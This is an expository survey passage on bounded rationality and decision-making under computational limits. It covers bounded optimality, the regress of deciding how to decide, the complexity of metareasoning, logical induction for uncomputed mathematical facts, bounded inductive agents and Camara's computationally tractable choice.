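The automaton plays safe in state 0 and takes the risk in every other state. Because it gets no signals while playing safe, it occasionally moves from state 0 to state 1 to test conditions. Someone who always knew whether times were good would average 0.5 per round. In simulations, a five-state automaton averaged more than 0.4, and a two-state automaton averaged more than 0.15. Always taking the risk averages 0. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that automata of this type get arbitrarily close to the best possible average as the number of states grows, if the times change rarely enough. The automata also behave much like the model that did best in a contest to predict how people make such choices.

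Someone has to set the limit, just as someone has to set the penalty for computation in Halpern and Pass's model. Halpern and colleagues note that the right penalty can reproduce a limit. For example, if the first five states carry no penalty and any further state carries a prohibitive one, the chooser will pick the best automaton with five states. Finding that automaton is a separate problem. Wilson solved it for a world that stays the same, but Halpern and colleagues could not solve it for a world that changes.

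### Judging programs instead of acts

The best automaton with five states is an example of bounded optimality. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed this property as a goal for artificial intelligence and compared it with three other standards.

| Standard | What an agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Take the best act at every moment, leaving no time for computing |
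| Calculative rationality | Eventually produce the act that was best when it started computing |
| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, find the best combination of computations and act |
| Bounded optimality | Run the best program that its machine can run in its environment |

An agent can be perfectly rational only in the simplest environments, because choosing takes time. A calculatively rational chess program would eventually find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to be useful. Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II rationality as metalevel rationality, which means selecting computations optimally. They think full metalevel rationality is seldom useful, because selecting the computations also takes time and is often harder than the original decision.

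Bounded optimality applies to programs. For a machine *M* and an environment *E*, let V(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the value that program *l* achieves when *M* runs it in *E*. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for *M* achieves a higher value in *E*. Suppose a machine is asked for a series of digits of π, with one minute for each, and earns $100 for each correct answer. It can compute half of the digits in the time allowed, and the other half are as remote as Savage's.

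| Program | Near places | Remote places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always compute | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Compute near places, guess remote ones | $100 | $10 | $55 |

The third program is bounded-optimal if no other program the machine can run does better, even though it gives the wrong digit for nine remote places out of ten. Judged as acts, those answers are mistakes, because the machine could have printed the right digit. But no available program can satisfy a rule that demands the right digit every time. For this reason, Russell and Subramanian judge programs instead. A designer can choose only the program, which produces both the acts and the computations.

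The environment has to contain a range of questions, because the best program for a single question would just print the answer. Russell and Subramanian observe that metalevel rationality and bounded optimality coincide when a designer builds an agent to make one decision in one situation.

They also count a result from game theory as an early example of bounded optimality. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, players without computational limits always defect in equilibrium. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are finite automata and their number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

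Russell and Subramanian construct provably bounded-optimal programs for a class of simple machines, and illustrate the method with an automated mail-sorting facility. For more complex systems they define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality, and construct programs that have it whatever the time limits. They expect little disagreement that bounded optimality is desirable, but leave open whether it can define artificial intelligence. Bounded optimality has a drawback as advice, because someone already making a decision cannot stop to redesign the program they are running.

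### Deciding how to decide

One objection to Good's advice is that someone who weighs the cost of thinking must decide how long to think, which itself takes thought, and so must also decide how long to think about that. The same problem arises for economists who explain imperfect choices by assuming that people use the best decision procedure, given its cost. As Lipman (1991) puts it in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, a person who cannot find the best act is unlikely to find the best procedure either.

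In Lipman's example, someone can take $100 or the value of a complicated function, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. Only about one number in 1,150 of that length is prime. If the number is random, the function is worth about $199.83, and checking whether the number is prime before choosing is worth less than 9 cents. But a person who doesn't know how rare primes are can't calculate these values. They could look it up, but would first have to decide whether that was worth the trouble.

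One reply is that less is at stake at each higher level. In the bet that opened this section, getting the digit for free would be worth $90 more than guessing. When the computation might cost either $20 or $200, the best plan was worth $35. Knowing in advance which cost applied would raise that to $45, so a bettor should pay an expert at most $10 to find out. Suppose an expert charges $4, and half of all experts know nothing and admit it. Hiring one then brings the value to $36. Finding out beforehand whether this expert is any good would bring it to $38, so that inquiry is worth only $2. A sensible person would therefore soon stop. But these figures depend on costs and probabilities that the bettor may not know, and further thought sometimes reveals a much better method, which would raise the stakes again.

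Doyle's account of rationality suggests another reply. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion with similar tastes may choose well without comparing anything. Doyle calls such choices implicitly rational. On this view, a person can stop thinking at the right time out of habit, so the infinite regress of decisions never begins. A bounded-optimal program is similar because its stopping rule is built in. However, this reply leaves open which habit to have.

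Lipman's own reply is a way of describing the person that starts with the list of possible acts. It then adds every way the person could resolve their uncertainty about those acts, such as using a calculator. They may also be uncertain about the calculator, so the list grows to include every way of resolving that, such as reading the manual, and so on. The regress ends if the list reaches a fixed point, where every means of resolving uncertainty about the options is already one of the options. Lipman proves that a fixed point always exists. An endless series of levels numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on may not reach it, because the combined list can leave new uncertainties. A series that continues beyond all the finite numbers eventually does.

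The economist needs this series to describe the options as the person in the model sees them, but the person does not have to think through it. Lipman then assumes that the person takes whichever option seems best to them, because nothing else would explain the choice. Economists can therefore assume an optimal procedure without being inconsistent. This does not show that anyone thinks for a sensible length of time, since Lipman allows that people's view of their options may be entirely wrong.

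Others have drawn a less favourable conclusion from the regress. Lipman mentions that Mongin and Walliser (1988), in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision*, took a quite different approach and reached different conclusions. Mongin (2000), in *Does optimization imply rationality*, argues that the regress is a significant reason to deny that optimising is always rational. This claim is more surprising than its converse, already widely accepted by economists, that a person can be rational without optimising.

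### Choosing what to think about

Even without a regress, choosing what to think about can be intractable. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm prove this for three simple forms of the problem.

One problem is how an agent should divide its computing time among several tasks. For example, a newspaper has to plan delivery routes in three cities before the vans leave, and it knows exactly how much money each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it does best to spend three on one city and two on another, saving 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city and save 4. Deciding whether some division of the time reaches a target saving is NP-complete.

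The proof turns a knapsack problem, such as that of the shopper with a budget of 10, into the newspaper's problem. Item A costs 6 and is worth 30, while B and C each cost 5 and are worth 20. Each item becomes a city where computing saves nothing for as many minutes as the item costs, then saves $1 a minute up to the item's value. The newspaper has 50 minutes, the budget of 10 plus a target of 40. Spending 25 minutes on each of B and C saves $40. Starting with A takes 36 minutes to save $30, and the remaining 14 minutes save only $9 more. To save $40 in 50 minutes, the newspaper can lose at most 10 minutes to unproductive starts, so it has to solve the shopper's problem.

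The difficulty arises because an algorithm can run for a while before it improves the result. If each minute of computing improved the result by no more than the minute before, there would be a polynomial-time method. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that this condition often fails because algorithms need time to set up before they produce any improvement. The delay also causes trouble for a program that checks only whether the next few seconds of computing are worth the time, because it may stop just before the computing starts to help.

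The next problem is to choose which acts to investigate. A robot can dig at one of three sites or stay idle, and it has time to run only some of the available tests.

| Option | Chance of metal | Utility if found | Time for test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig for gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Dig for silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Dig for copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not dig | – | 1 | – |

The test for gold is slightly unreliable and the others are perfect. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, only gold could be better, so it should test for gold next. If there is no silver, it should test for copper, which is more likely to be there. This plan gives an average utility of about 2.28, compared with 2.23 for starting with gold. With many options, finding the best first test is NP-hard, even when each option allows only one test and the only possible values are −1,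 0 and 1.

In the remaining problem, the agent must identify its situation using a limited number of tests. A robot at the edge of a gap must find out whether it faces a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen, then choose the second test based on what it hears. Planning such tests is PSPACE-hard in general, because each result is a chance event that the plan must allow for, as in the party puzzle when a coin decided whether Quentin came.

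These worst-case results are a serious obstacle to type II rationality in its literal form, which requires the best selection of computations for every decision. An agent could avoid one intractable problem only by solving another. Protos avoids this problem by using an approximation, so its stopping time is not guaranteed to be the best. Conitzer and Sandholm do not offer the results as an argument against reasoning about reasoning.

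The proofs apply to agents with a fixed amount of time, and Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how hard the problems are when time has a price. If each minute of computing costs the newspaper the same amount and there is no deadline, it can consider each city separately, which makes the first problem easy. But the answers may not suit a newspaper with a deadline. At any price below 80 cents a minute, all three cities in the example are worth computing, which takes 86 minutes. Between 80 and about 83 cents, only A is worth computing. No constant price leads the newspaper to choose B and C, the best use of 50 minutes. A charge that rises steeply at the deadline would lead it to the right choice, but the problem would then be as hard as before.

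Halpern and Pass's model defines the best machine for someone with given beliefs and costs, without requiring that person to find it. Someone who had to find it might face an infinite set of machines, which Halpern and Pass note may have no best member. The model therefore counts the cost of running a machine but not the cost of choosing one, unless the modeller adds that cost to the machine's complexity. The orthodox theory similarly defines the best act without accounting for the search for it.

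With limited automata and bounded optimality, a designer does the search. The agent does not need to solve Conitzer and Sandholm's problems before each decision, and the designer can spend months on a program that runs in a fraction of a second. This helps when the agent will face many similar decisions. But the designer has to choose among a vast number of programs, and Russell and Subramanian's proofs of optimality cover only simple machines. For anything more complex, the designer may also have to stop searching without knowing whether a better program exists.

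## What should one believe about a calculation one has not done?

In the calculations about the effort of thinking, a bettor who had not computed a remote digit of π could assign a probability of one in ten to its being a 7. The axioms of probability do not allow this, because they require the statement "the digit is a 7" to have probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

### Why the axioms demand certainty

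Suppose that statement A implies statement B. Then B is true whenever A is, and perhaps in some other cases too. These two groups of cases do not overlap, so their probabilities add up:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

If A logically implies B, then P(B) equals P(A) plus the probability that B is true and A is false. No probability is negative, so P(B) is at least as high as P(A). In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) apply this to the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies that it is, so anyone who obeys the probability axioms must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument requires them to be certain that it is not.

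Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the axioms by arguing that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 60 per cent to rain and 60 per cent to no rain. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. They will have spent $1.20 and will get back exactly $1.

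A bettor who is 10 per cent sure of a 7 can lose in a similar way. This bettor considers 10 cents a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. Suppose an opponent has computed the digit. If it is a 7, the opponent buys a ticket and the bettor loses 90 cents. If it is any other digit, the opponent sells the bettor a worthless ticket for 10 cents. De Finetti's test counts either loss as certain, because there is no logically possible case in which the bettor avoids it.

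### Irrationality or ignorance?

An opponent who has peeked at a coin under a cup can also win every time against someone who thinks heads and tails equally likely. Nobody would call that person irrational. They pass de Finetti's test because the coin could have landed the other way, but in practice they are in the same position as the bettor on π, since both lose to an opponent who knows something they don't. The philosopher Ellery Eells raised this objection in 1990. A person would have to know every logical truth to be safe from every such opponent.

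The bettor on rain has less of an excuse, since the opponent needed only to add two numbers that the bettor also had. This suggests that a sure loss shows irrationality when the bettor could have foreseen it, and ignorance otherwise. But foreseeing a loss can take any amount of work. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of asking whether a long row of ones joined by plus signs has an even sum, which most people have to count to answer. Offering even odds on a row of sixteen ones is careless, while offering them on the digit of π in place 10¹⁰⁰ is not, so a test that allows for ignorance but not carelessness has to distinguish these cases.

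### What a person knows to be possible

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), Hacking proposed to replace logical possibility with possibility for a person. A statement is possible for a person if they do not know that it is false. A person can know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B, because they have not inferred B.

On this view, a bettor who has not computed the digit may give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10 per cent. The bettor on rain still breaks the rules, because they know that it will either rain or not. Deduction becomes a way of learning, much like looking at the coin. If a partial calculation showed that the digit was odd, the bettor could raise the probability of each of the five remaining digits to 20 per cent.

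Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals of this kind relax the axioms until a person has proved the relevant implication, but do not settle what the probabilities should be before then. Hacking's condition also allows a bettor who has computed nothing to be 99 per cent sure that the digit is a 9, so it explains why 10 per cent is permissible but not why it is better than 99.

Daniel Garber took up the same problem in 1983 because of a puzzle that philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, the result strongly supported his theory, although nobody had made a new observation. A logically omniscient scientist could not have learned anything from Einstein's calculation. Jeffrey adds to Garber's treatment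 of the old-evidence puzzle in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*.

Garber's solution is to treat "this theory implies that orbit" as one more statement about which a scientist can be uncertain. For example, suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.2. The physicist thinks the implication has a probability of 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.2 if it is false. Once someone proves the implication, the probability of the theory rises to

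(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.43.

But Garber's scientist must still recognise every truth that depends only on the meanings of words such as "and", "or" and "not". The scientist must therefore know at once whether any set of clues about party guests has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem. Haim Gaifman suggested in 2004 that people should instead assign probabilities to only a limited stock of statements, and that these probabilities need to be consistent only with the deductions available within that stock.

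### Measuring the inconsistency

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, ask how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing, a challenge they had also discussed in "What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?" (2012). Besides proposals that limit which statements have probabilities, they consider an idea of I. J. Good's, in which an assistant gives a statistician only part of the available information. A bettor who is told only that somebody has written down a digit can give each digit a probability of 10 per cent without breaking the probability axioms. But a real bettor knows that the digit comes from π, and would have to disregard that evidence to use this method.

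Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to keep de Finetti's standard. They accept that the bettor's probabilities are incoherent, meaning that an opponent can choose bets that guarantee the bettor a loss. They measure the rate of incoherence as the size of that guaranteed loss relative to the size of the bets.

One way to define the rate is to divide the guaranteed loss by the total that both sides have at stake. If the digit is a 7 and the bettor sells a ticket on it for 10 cents, the bettor risks 90 cents, the opponent risks 10, and the bettor is sure to lose, so the rate is 0.9. If a partial calculation narrows the digit to 7 or 8, the bettor can price those two tickets at 50 cents each and the rest at zero, which reduces the rate to 0.5. Finishing the calculation reduces it to 0. Partial work therefore improves the bettor's score on this measure, whereas de Finetti's test only separates the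 coherent from the incoherent.

However, a bettor who has calculated nothing can also reduce this rate to 0.5 by pricing all ten tickets at 50 cents. No single price is wrong by more than 50 cents, but the bettor would pay $5 for a full set of tickets, only one of which pays $1. An opponent who knows nothing about π could sell the bettor that set and make $4. The same opponent could not guarantee a profit against a bettor who prices each ticket at 10 cents. A test that distinguishes these two bettors has to account for how much the opponent has calculated.

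### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues developed such a test by limiting how much computing the opponent can do. They imagine a market with a share for every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, the reasoner sets a price for each share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 75 per cent.

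Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction publishes theorems. For example, on day *n* it might publish everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most *n* characters. Traders use the theorems and the history of prices to decide what to buy and sell. A trader is efficiently computable if it can work out its strategy for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*.

On a given day, a trader has a possible net worth for each way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if its possible net worth, across all days and all these labellings, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, a trader can buy one share a day. Once the theorem appears, every share is worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without end.

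A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose shares in two statements cost 20 and 30 cents, and the trader buys ten of each for $5 in total. If someone then proves that at least one of the two statements is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which statement is true.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if its prices meet the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. De Finetti's test requires safety from every opponent, even one who has worked out a remote digit of π, however long the calculation took. The logical induction criterion is weaker because it covers only opponents with limited computing time and allows losses to each of them as long as the total stays bounded.

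Traders' orders must also change gradually as prices change, because some statements refer to their own prices. Consider the statement "this share costs less than 50 cents today". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and the share is worth $1. Otherwise the statement is false and the share is worth nothing. A trader who switched abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or more would make money at every possible price. Under the restriction, a trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between. Reflective oracles avoid a similar paradox by answering at random.

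Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion for any process of deduction. Each day, their algorithm adds more traders to a single firm. It gives each trader a budget and half the previous trader's share of the firm, which limits the firm's total losses. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. If any trader could exploit these prices, the firm could too, so no trader can.

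### What the criterion guarantees

If no method with similar computing time can predict the digits of π, a logical inductor's probability that the *n*th digit is a 7 approaches 10 per cent as *n* grows. If the price of a share that pays $1 when the digit is a 7 stayed below 10 cents, a trader could profit without limit by buying day after day. If it stayed above 10 cents, the trader could do the same by selling. The criterion rules out such profits, and so gives the reason Hacking's proposal lacked for preferring 10 per cent to 99.

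A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can verify them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program on a particular input *n* proves it for that input, but the run may not finish until long after day *n*. The statement about input *n* is quick to write down, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its price on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows. They compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who had to check Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. Once enough of them had turned out to be right, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before seeing a proof.

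The price of every statement eventually settles, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy shares in the statement when the price was low and sell them when it was high. The final prices obey the ordinary axioms of probability, so the inductor approaches the ideal of logical omniscience but does not reach it on any day.

Garrabrant and colleagues collect 17 features that earlier writers wanted in a theory of uncertainty about logic and prove that their algorithm has 12 of them. No method could have all 17. Gaifman, for example, wanted a reasoner to end up certain of a true general statement as it checks more and more cases, but no computable method can do this and also have beliefs that become logically consistent in the limit.

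### Guarantees without a deadline

The guarantees do not apply to any particular day. If an inductor's prices for the first billion days were replaced with absurd ones, it would still meet the criterion. The criterion therefore does not determine what to believe about one digit of π today.

There is also no general way to calculate how long a theorem's price will take to settle near $1. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every margin, a deadline after which the price stays within that margin of $1. We could then find out whether any given statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while also searching for a margin and a day after its deadline on which the price is below $1 by more than that margin. The first search succeeds if the statement is a theorem, and the second succeeds if it isn't, because the price of a non-theorem stays some distance below $1 forever. But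 no program can determine whether each statement of arithmetic is a theorem, so no program can compute the deadlines.

The algorithm is also extremely slow. To keep each trader within its budget, it has to consider every labelling of statements that fits the theorems proved so far. With 60 independent statements, there are 2⁶⁰ labellings. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also has no way to decide which statements are worth working on, so someone making a decision cannot direct it to the calculation that matters. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper bound on what a reasoner with limited computing can do, and no useful estimate of how much computing a task needs.

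### From beliefs to choices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities fails, because an agent needs values for acts it does not take. If the agent wrongly expects an act to go badly, it will avoid the act and never discover the mistake. Occasional random experiments can correct this, but Oesterheld et al. do not think a theory should require rational agents to choose at random.

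Assigning values to acts an agent does not take can lead to a contradiction, as in the following problem. An agent can take a sure payment of ½ or a gamble that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure payment in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always picks the better option would have to choose one of these. If it takes the sure payment, the gamble would have paid 1, so the gamble was better. If it takes the gamble, it gets 0, so the sure payment was better. No such agent can therefore exist, for the same reason that no predictor can be right about its own diagonal agent.

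Oesterheld and colleagues' theory leaves out the rewards of options the agent doesn't take. An agent faces an endless series of choice problems. In each round it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, such as all those computable within a certain time. For each round, a hypothesis specifies a recommended option and the reward to expect from taking it.

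The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. Over those tests, the total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit.

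The agent may therefore ignore an attractive promise only if the hypothesis has a bad enough record. Suppose that in round *t* the agent can take a sure payment *x* or a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, and that it cannot predict these digits better than chance. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises *x*. This promise is always exactly right, so the hypothesis's record never falls and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so after 1,000 tests the hypothesis's record is about +10. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least 0.49 too, and the same argument works for any promise below 0.5.

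The rule against overestimation then requires the agent to actually earn, on average, at least the larger of *x* and 0.5. It can do this only by taking the bet in nearly all rounds where *x* is below 0.5 and the sure payment in nearly all rounds where *x* is above 0.5. A hypothesis that predicts 0.7 for the bet will have a record of about −200 after 1,000 tests, so the agent can reject it.

In the self-referring gamble problem, the agent learns to take the sure payment almost every time. Whenever the agent chooses the gamble, it pays 0, and the theory does not take into account what the gamble would have paid otherwise.

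### How to build such an agent

The main existence theorem (Theorem 1) states that an algorithm can meet both conditions if a program can list all the hypotheses and compute what they recommend. The algorithm holds an auction every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, determines the agent's choice and estimate, and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money and can no longer win. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round, so even one that has lost everything will eventually be tested again.

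The allowances have to shrink towards zero, because they pay for the agent's overestimates. In the proof's example, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. Suppose hypothesis 1 reliably earns 0.4 and hypothesis 10 would earn 0.5. Hypothesis 10 cannot win an auction until its allowances add up to 0.4, which takes more than 10¹⁷ rounds. A more generous schedule would shorten the wait, but the theorem does not limit how long it can be, so the agent may choose badly for a very long time.

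The agent also needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If a hypothesis had as much time as the agent, it could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise a higher reward. The agent would then never test that hypothesis and would have no record to justify rejecting it.

The boundedly rational inductive agent, like a logical inductor, learns by letting many simple strategies compete for money, and it is guaranteed to do well only in the long run. It learns from rewards rather than proofs, and it estimates only what its own choices will earn, whereas a logical inductor assigns a probability to every mathematical statement, including those that no one will ever bet on. The agent's estimates need not be consistent with one another as probabilities are, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would ensure that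 they were.

The need for rewards is a serious limitation in Savage's example. If nobody can compute the digit, nobody can pay out on it, and the agent learns nothing from the bet. It has to learn from digits that somebody does compute and apply the lesson to the remote one. Even then, the theory does not require it to get any particular bet right. Oesterheld and colleagues state that no theory could give the right odds in practice for any given mathematical question, or the best use of ten hours of computing on any given problem.

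### Predictors and other agents

If one option is sure to pay at least a certain amount, and an efficient method can identify the option and the amount, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run (Theorem 3). In a repeated Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, taking one box always pays $1,000,000, so the agent learns to take one box. This is the choice evidential decision theory recommends, but the agent reaches it without calculating conditional probabilities. A causal theorist can still object that in each round the two boxes together held $1,000 more than the one the agent took. This makes no difference under the theory, because its standard for evaluating an agent depends only on what the agent receives.

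Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each considers only the present round (Theorem 5). With the payoffs used earlier, a player can always secure 1 point by defecting. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than that, some pair of these agents settles into that pattern or one as close to it as desired. Cooperating in every round is such a pattern, but so is defecting in 99 rounds out of 100 and cooperating in the other. The conditions for bounded inductive rationality do not determine which of these patterns two agents will reach.

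## What follows if rational choice has to be tractable?

Logical inductors and bounded inductive agents relax the orthodox requirements because no program could meet them. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) keeps the axioms of expected utility and adds the requirement that a program be able to make all of the chooser's choices in a reasonable time. This limits the preferences the chooser can have. When many decisions come at once, the chooser has to behave like someone who splits the problem into small parts and decides them more or less separately.

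### Many decisions at once

Suppose a person faces *n* decisions, each with a short list of options, and can combine options freely across decisions. Camara calls this a product menu. The options are lotteries, and their results may depend on the same random event. A menu of 50 decisions with two options each lists 100 options but allows 2⁵⁰ combinations, as many as the foundation had with its 50 proposals.

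A choice rule specifies what the person would choose from every possible menu. Camara calls the rule rational if it always selects a combination with the highest expected utility under some continuous utility function. That function need not match what the person really wants. The rule is tractable if a Turing machine can carry it out in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description.

Camara assumes that menus list each lottery's payoffs and probabilities openly, because almost any choice would be hard if menus could describe lotteries indirectly. In one of Camara's examples, a holding company tells an investor that profits will be high if a certain travelling salesman problem has a short enough solution. Under Camara's assumption, every option is easy to interpret, and the difficulty comes from the number of combinations. Liu's doctor, by contrast, had only two acts and a test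 that was hard to interpret.

Tractability restricts a choice rule as a whole but doesn't rule out any particular choice, because a program can store the best option for each menu on any finite list and look it up when that menu appears.

### Deciding each part separately

Economists say that people bracket their choices narrowly when they make each decision without regard to the others. If a rational chooser does this, their utility function must be a sum with one term for each decision:

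*u*(*x*) = *u*₁(*x*₁) + *u*₂(*x*₂) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

Camara calls such a function additively separable. With 50 decisions and two options each, the chooser has to evaluate only 100 options.

Narrow bracketing can lead to worse choices when the decisions interact. In another of Camara's examples, a person chooses whether to get an apple if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails, and makes the same choice for a pear, with the same toss settling both. They can eat only one fruit before the other spoils, so their utility is 1 if they get any fruit and 0 otherwise.

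| Apple on | Pear on | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0.5 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 |
| Tails | Heads | 1 |
| Tails | Tails | 0.5 |

Each option on its own gives a fruit half the time, so someone who decides about the apple and the pear separately has no reason to prefer heads or tails for either, and may end up with half of what was available.

Comparing four rows is easy, but the party puzzle shows how the problem becomes hard. Its three clues were: Paula or Quentin came, Paula stayed away or Rosa came, and Quentin or Rosa stayed away. There are now three fruits, one for each guest, and a random draw of one of the clues replaces the coin. For each guest, the chooser picks the statement "came" or "stayed away" and gets that guest's fruit if the statement makes the drawn clue true. One fruit is as good as three, so the expected utility of a guest list is the share of clues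 it makes true. The list on which only Quentin stayed away is worth 1, as is the list on which only Quentin came. The other six lists each break one clue and are worth 2/3. Each statement on its own gives a fruit with probability 1/3, so considering the guests separately gives the chooser no guidance.

With many guests and clues, maximising expected utility means finding the guest list that makes the most clues true. This problem is NP-hard even when, as here, each clue contains only two statements.

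Camara's Theorem 1 extends this to every utility function that treats the decisions symmetrically, meaning that relabelling them makes no difference. If P differs from NP, a choice rule that is rational, tractable and symmetric must have an additively separable utility function. The proof uses the fact that if a symmetric function is not such a sum, there are two amounts *a* and *b* for which, with the results of the other decisions held fixed,

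*u*(*a*, *a*) + *u*(*b*, *b*) ≠ *u*(*a*, *b*) + *u*(*b*, *a*).

For the fruit, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. Camara shows how to use any such interaction to write clues into a menu. A program that always maximised expected utility could then find the guest list that makes the most clues true, or the one that makes the fewest true. Both problems are NP-hard.

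The theorem applies to a kind of investor that economists routinely assume, one who is risk-averse, cares only about total income and maximises expected utility. If an investor cares only about total income, utility is a function of *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ. Such a function is additively separable only if its graph is a straight line, which means that the investor is indifferent to risk. A risk-averse investor who cares only about total income therefore cannot maximise expected utility on every menu in polynomial time, unless P equals NP.

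### Decisions that depend on one another

Symmetry makes sense for sources of income, but not for groceries or for choosing where to live. Without symmetry, choice can be tractable even if some decisions interact. Suppose a person has to choose one of five cities and decide whether to buy each of 20 products, such as snow boots and a hammock. The value of each product depends on the city but not on the other products. The person can find the best purchases for each city, which takes 5 × 20 × 2 = 200 evaluations, and then choose the best city. Checking every combination would take more than five million evaluations.

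Camara calls this kind of procedure dynamic choice bracketing. To describe how much interaction between decisions it can handle, he draws a point for each decision and a line between any two whose contributions to utility cannot be separated. In the city example, each product has a line only to the city. In the fruit problem, every point has a line to every other. He measures the interaction by the Hadwiger number, which is the number of points in the largest fully connected network that one can make by deleting points and merging linked ones. It is 2 for the city and its products, however many products there are, but for the fruit it equals the number of decisions.

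By Theorems 2 and 3, a rational chooser's choices from product menus can be tractable if and only if the Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. Going from a thousand decisions to a million only doubles that limit. The program that computes the choices may use a hint of moderate length, such as a map of which decisions interact, that depends on the size of the menu but not on its contents. The "only if" part assumes a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, that satisfiability takes roughly exponential time even with such hints.

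### Doing better by breaking the axioms

Camara's other main result concerns someone who wants to maximise a particular expected utility but cannot do it exactly. Suppose a person values their total winnings at the square root of the amount in dollars and has 100 decisions to make. A machine will draw one ball at random from balls numbered 1 to 102. For each decision, the person can take a solo ticket, which pays $1 if the ball with that decision's number comes up, or a shared ticket, which pays $1 if ball 101 or ball 102 comes up.

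| Tickets | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 100 shared | 2/102 × √100 = 0.196 |
| 100 solo | 100/102 × 1 = 0.980 |
| 1 shared and 99 solo | (2 + 99)/102 = 0.990 |

Someone who makes each decision separately will always take the shared ticket, because it wins twice as often. They will usually win nothing and occasionally win $100, which is worth only ten times as much to them as $1. Their expected utility is about a fifth of the best available, and with 10,000 decisions it would be about 2 per cent of the best available.

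Camara proves that acting on some other utility function doesn't help such a person. A rational and tractable chooser must treat a large group of the decisions separately, whichever utility function they follow, and one can build a menu like this around that group. The fraction of the best expected utility that the chooser can guarantee therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

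A simple "greedy" procedure does much better. It goes through the decisions in order and takes the best option in each, given the choices already made and assuming that all later decisions will pay nothing. In the first decision it takes the shared ticket. In the second, another shared ticket would add 2 × (√2 − 1)/102, or about 0.83/102, while a solo ticket would add 1/102, so it takes the solo ticket. It does the same in the remaining decisions and reaches the best combination in the table. It does not always find the best combination, but it guarantees at least half of the highest possible expected utility whenever more income never lowers utility and each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

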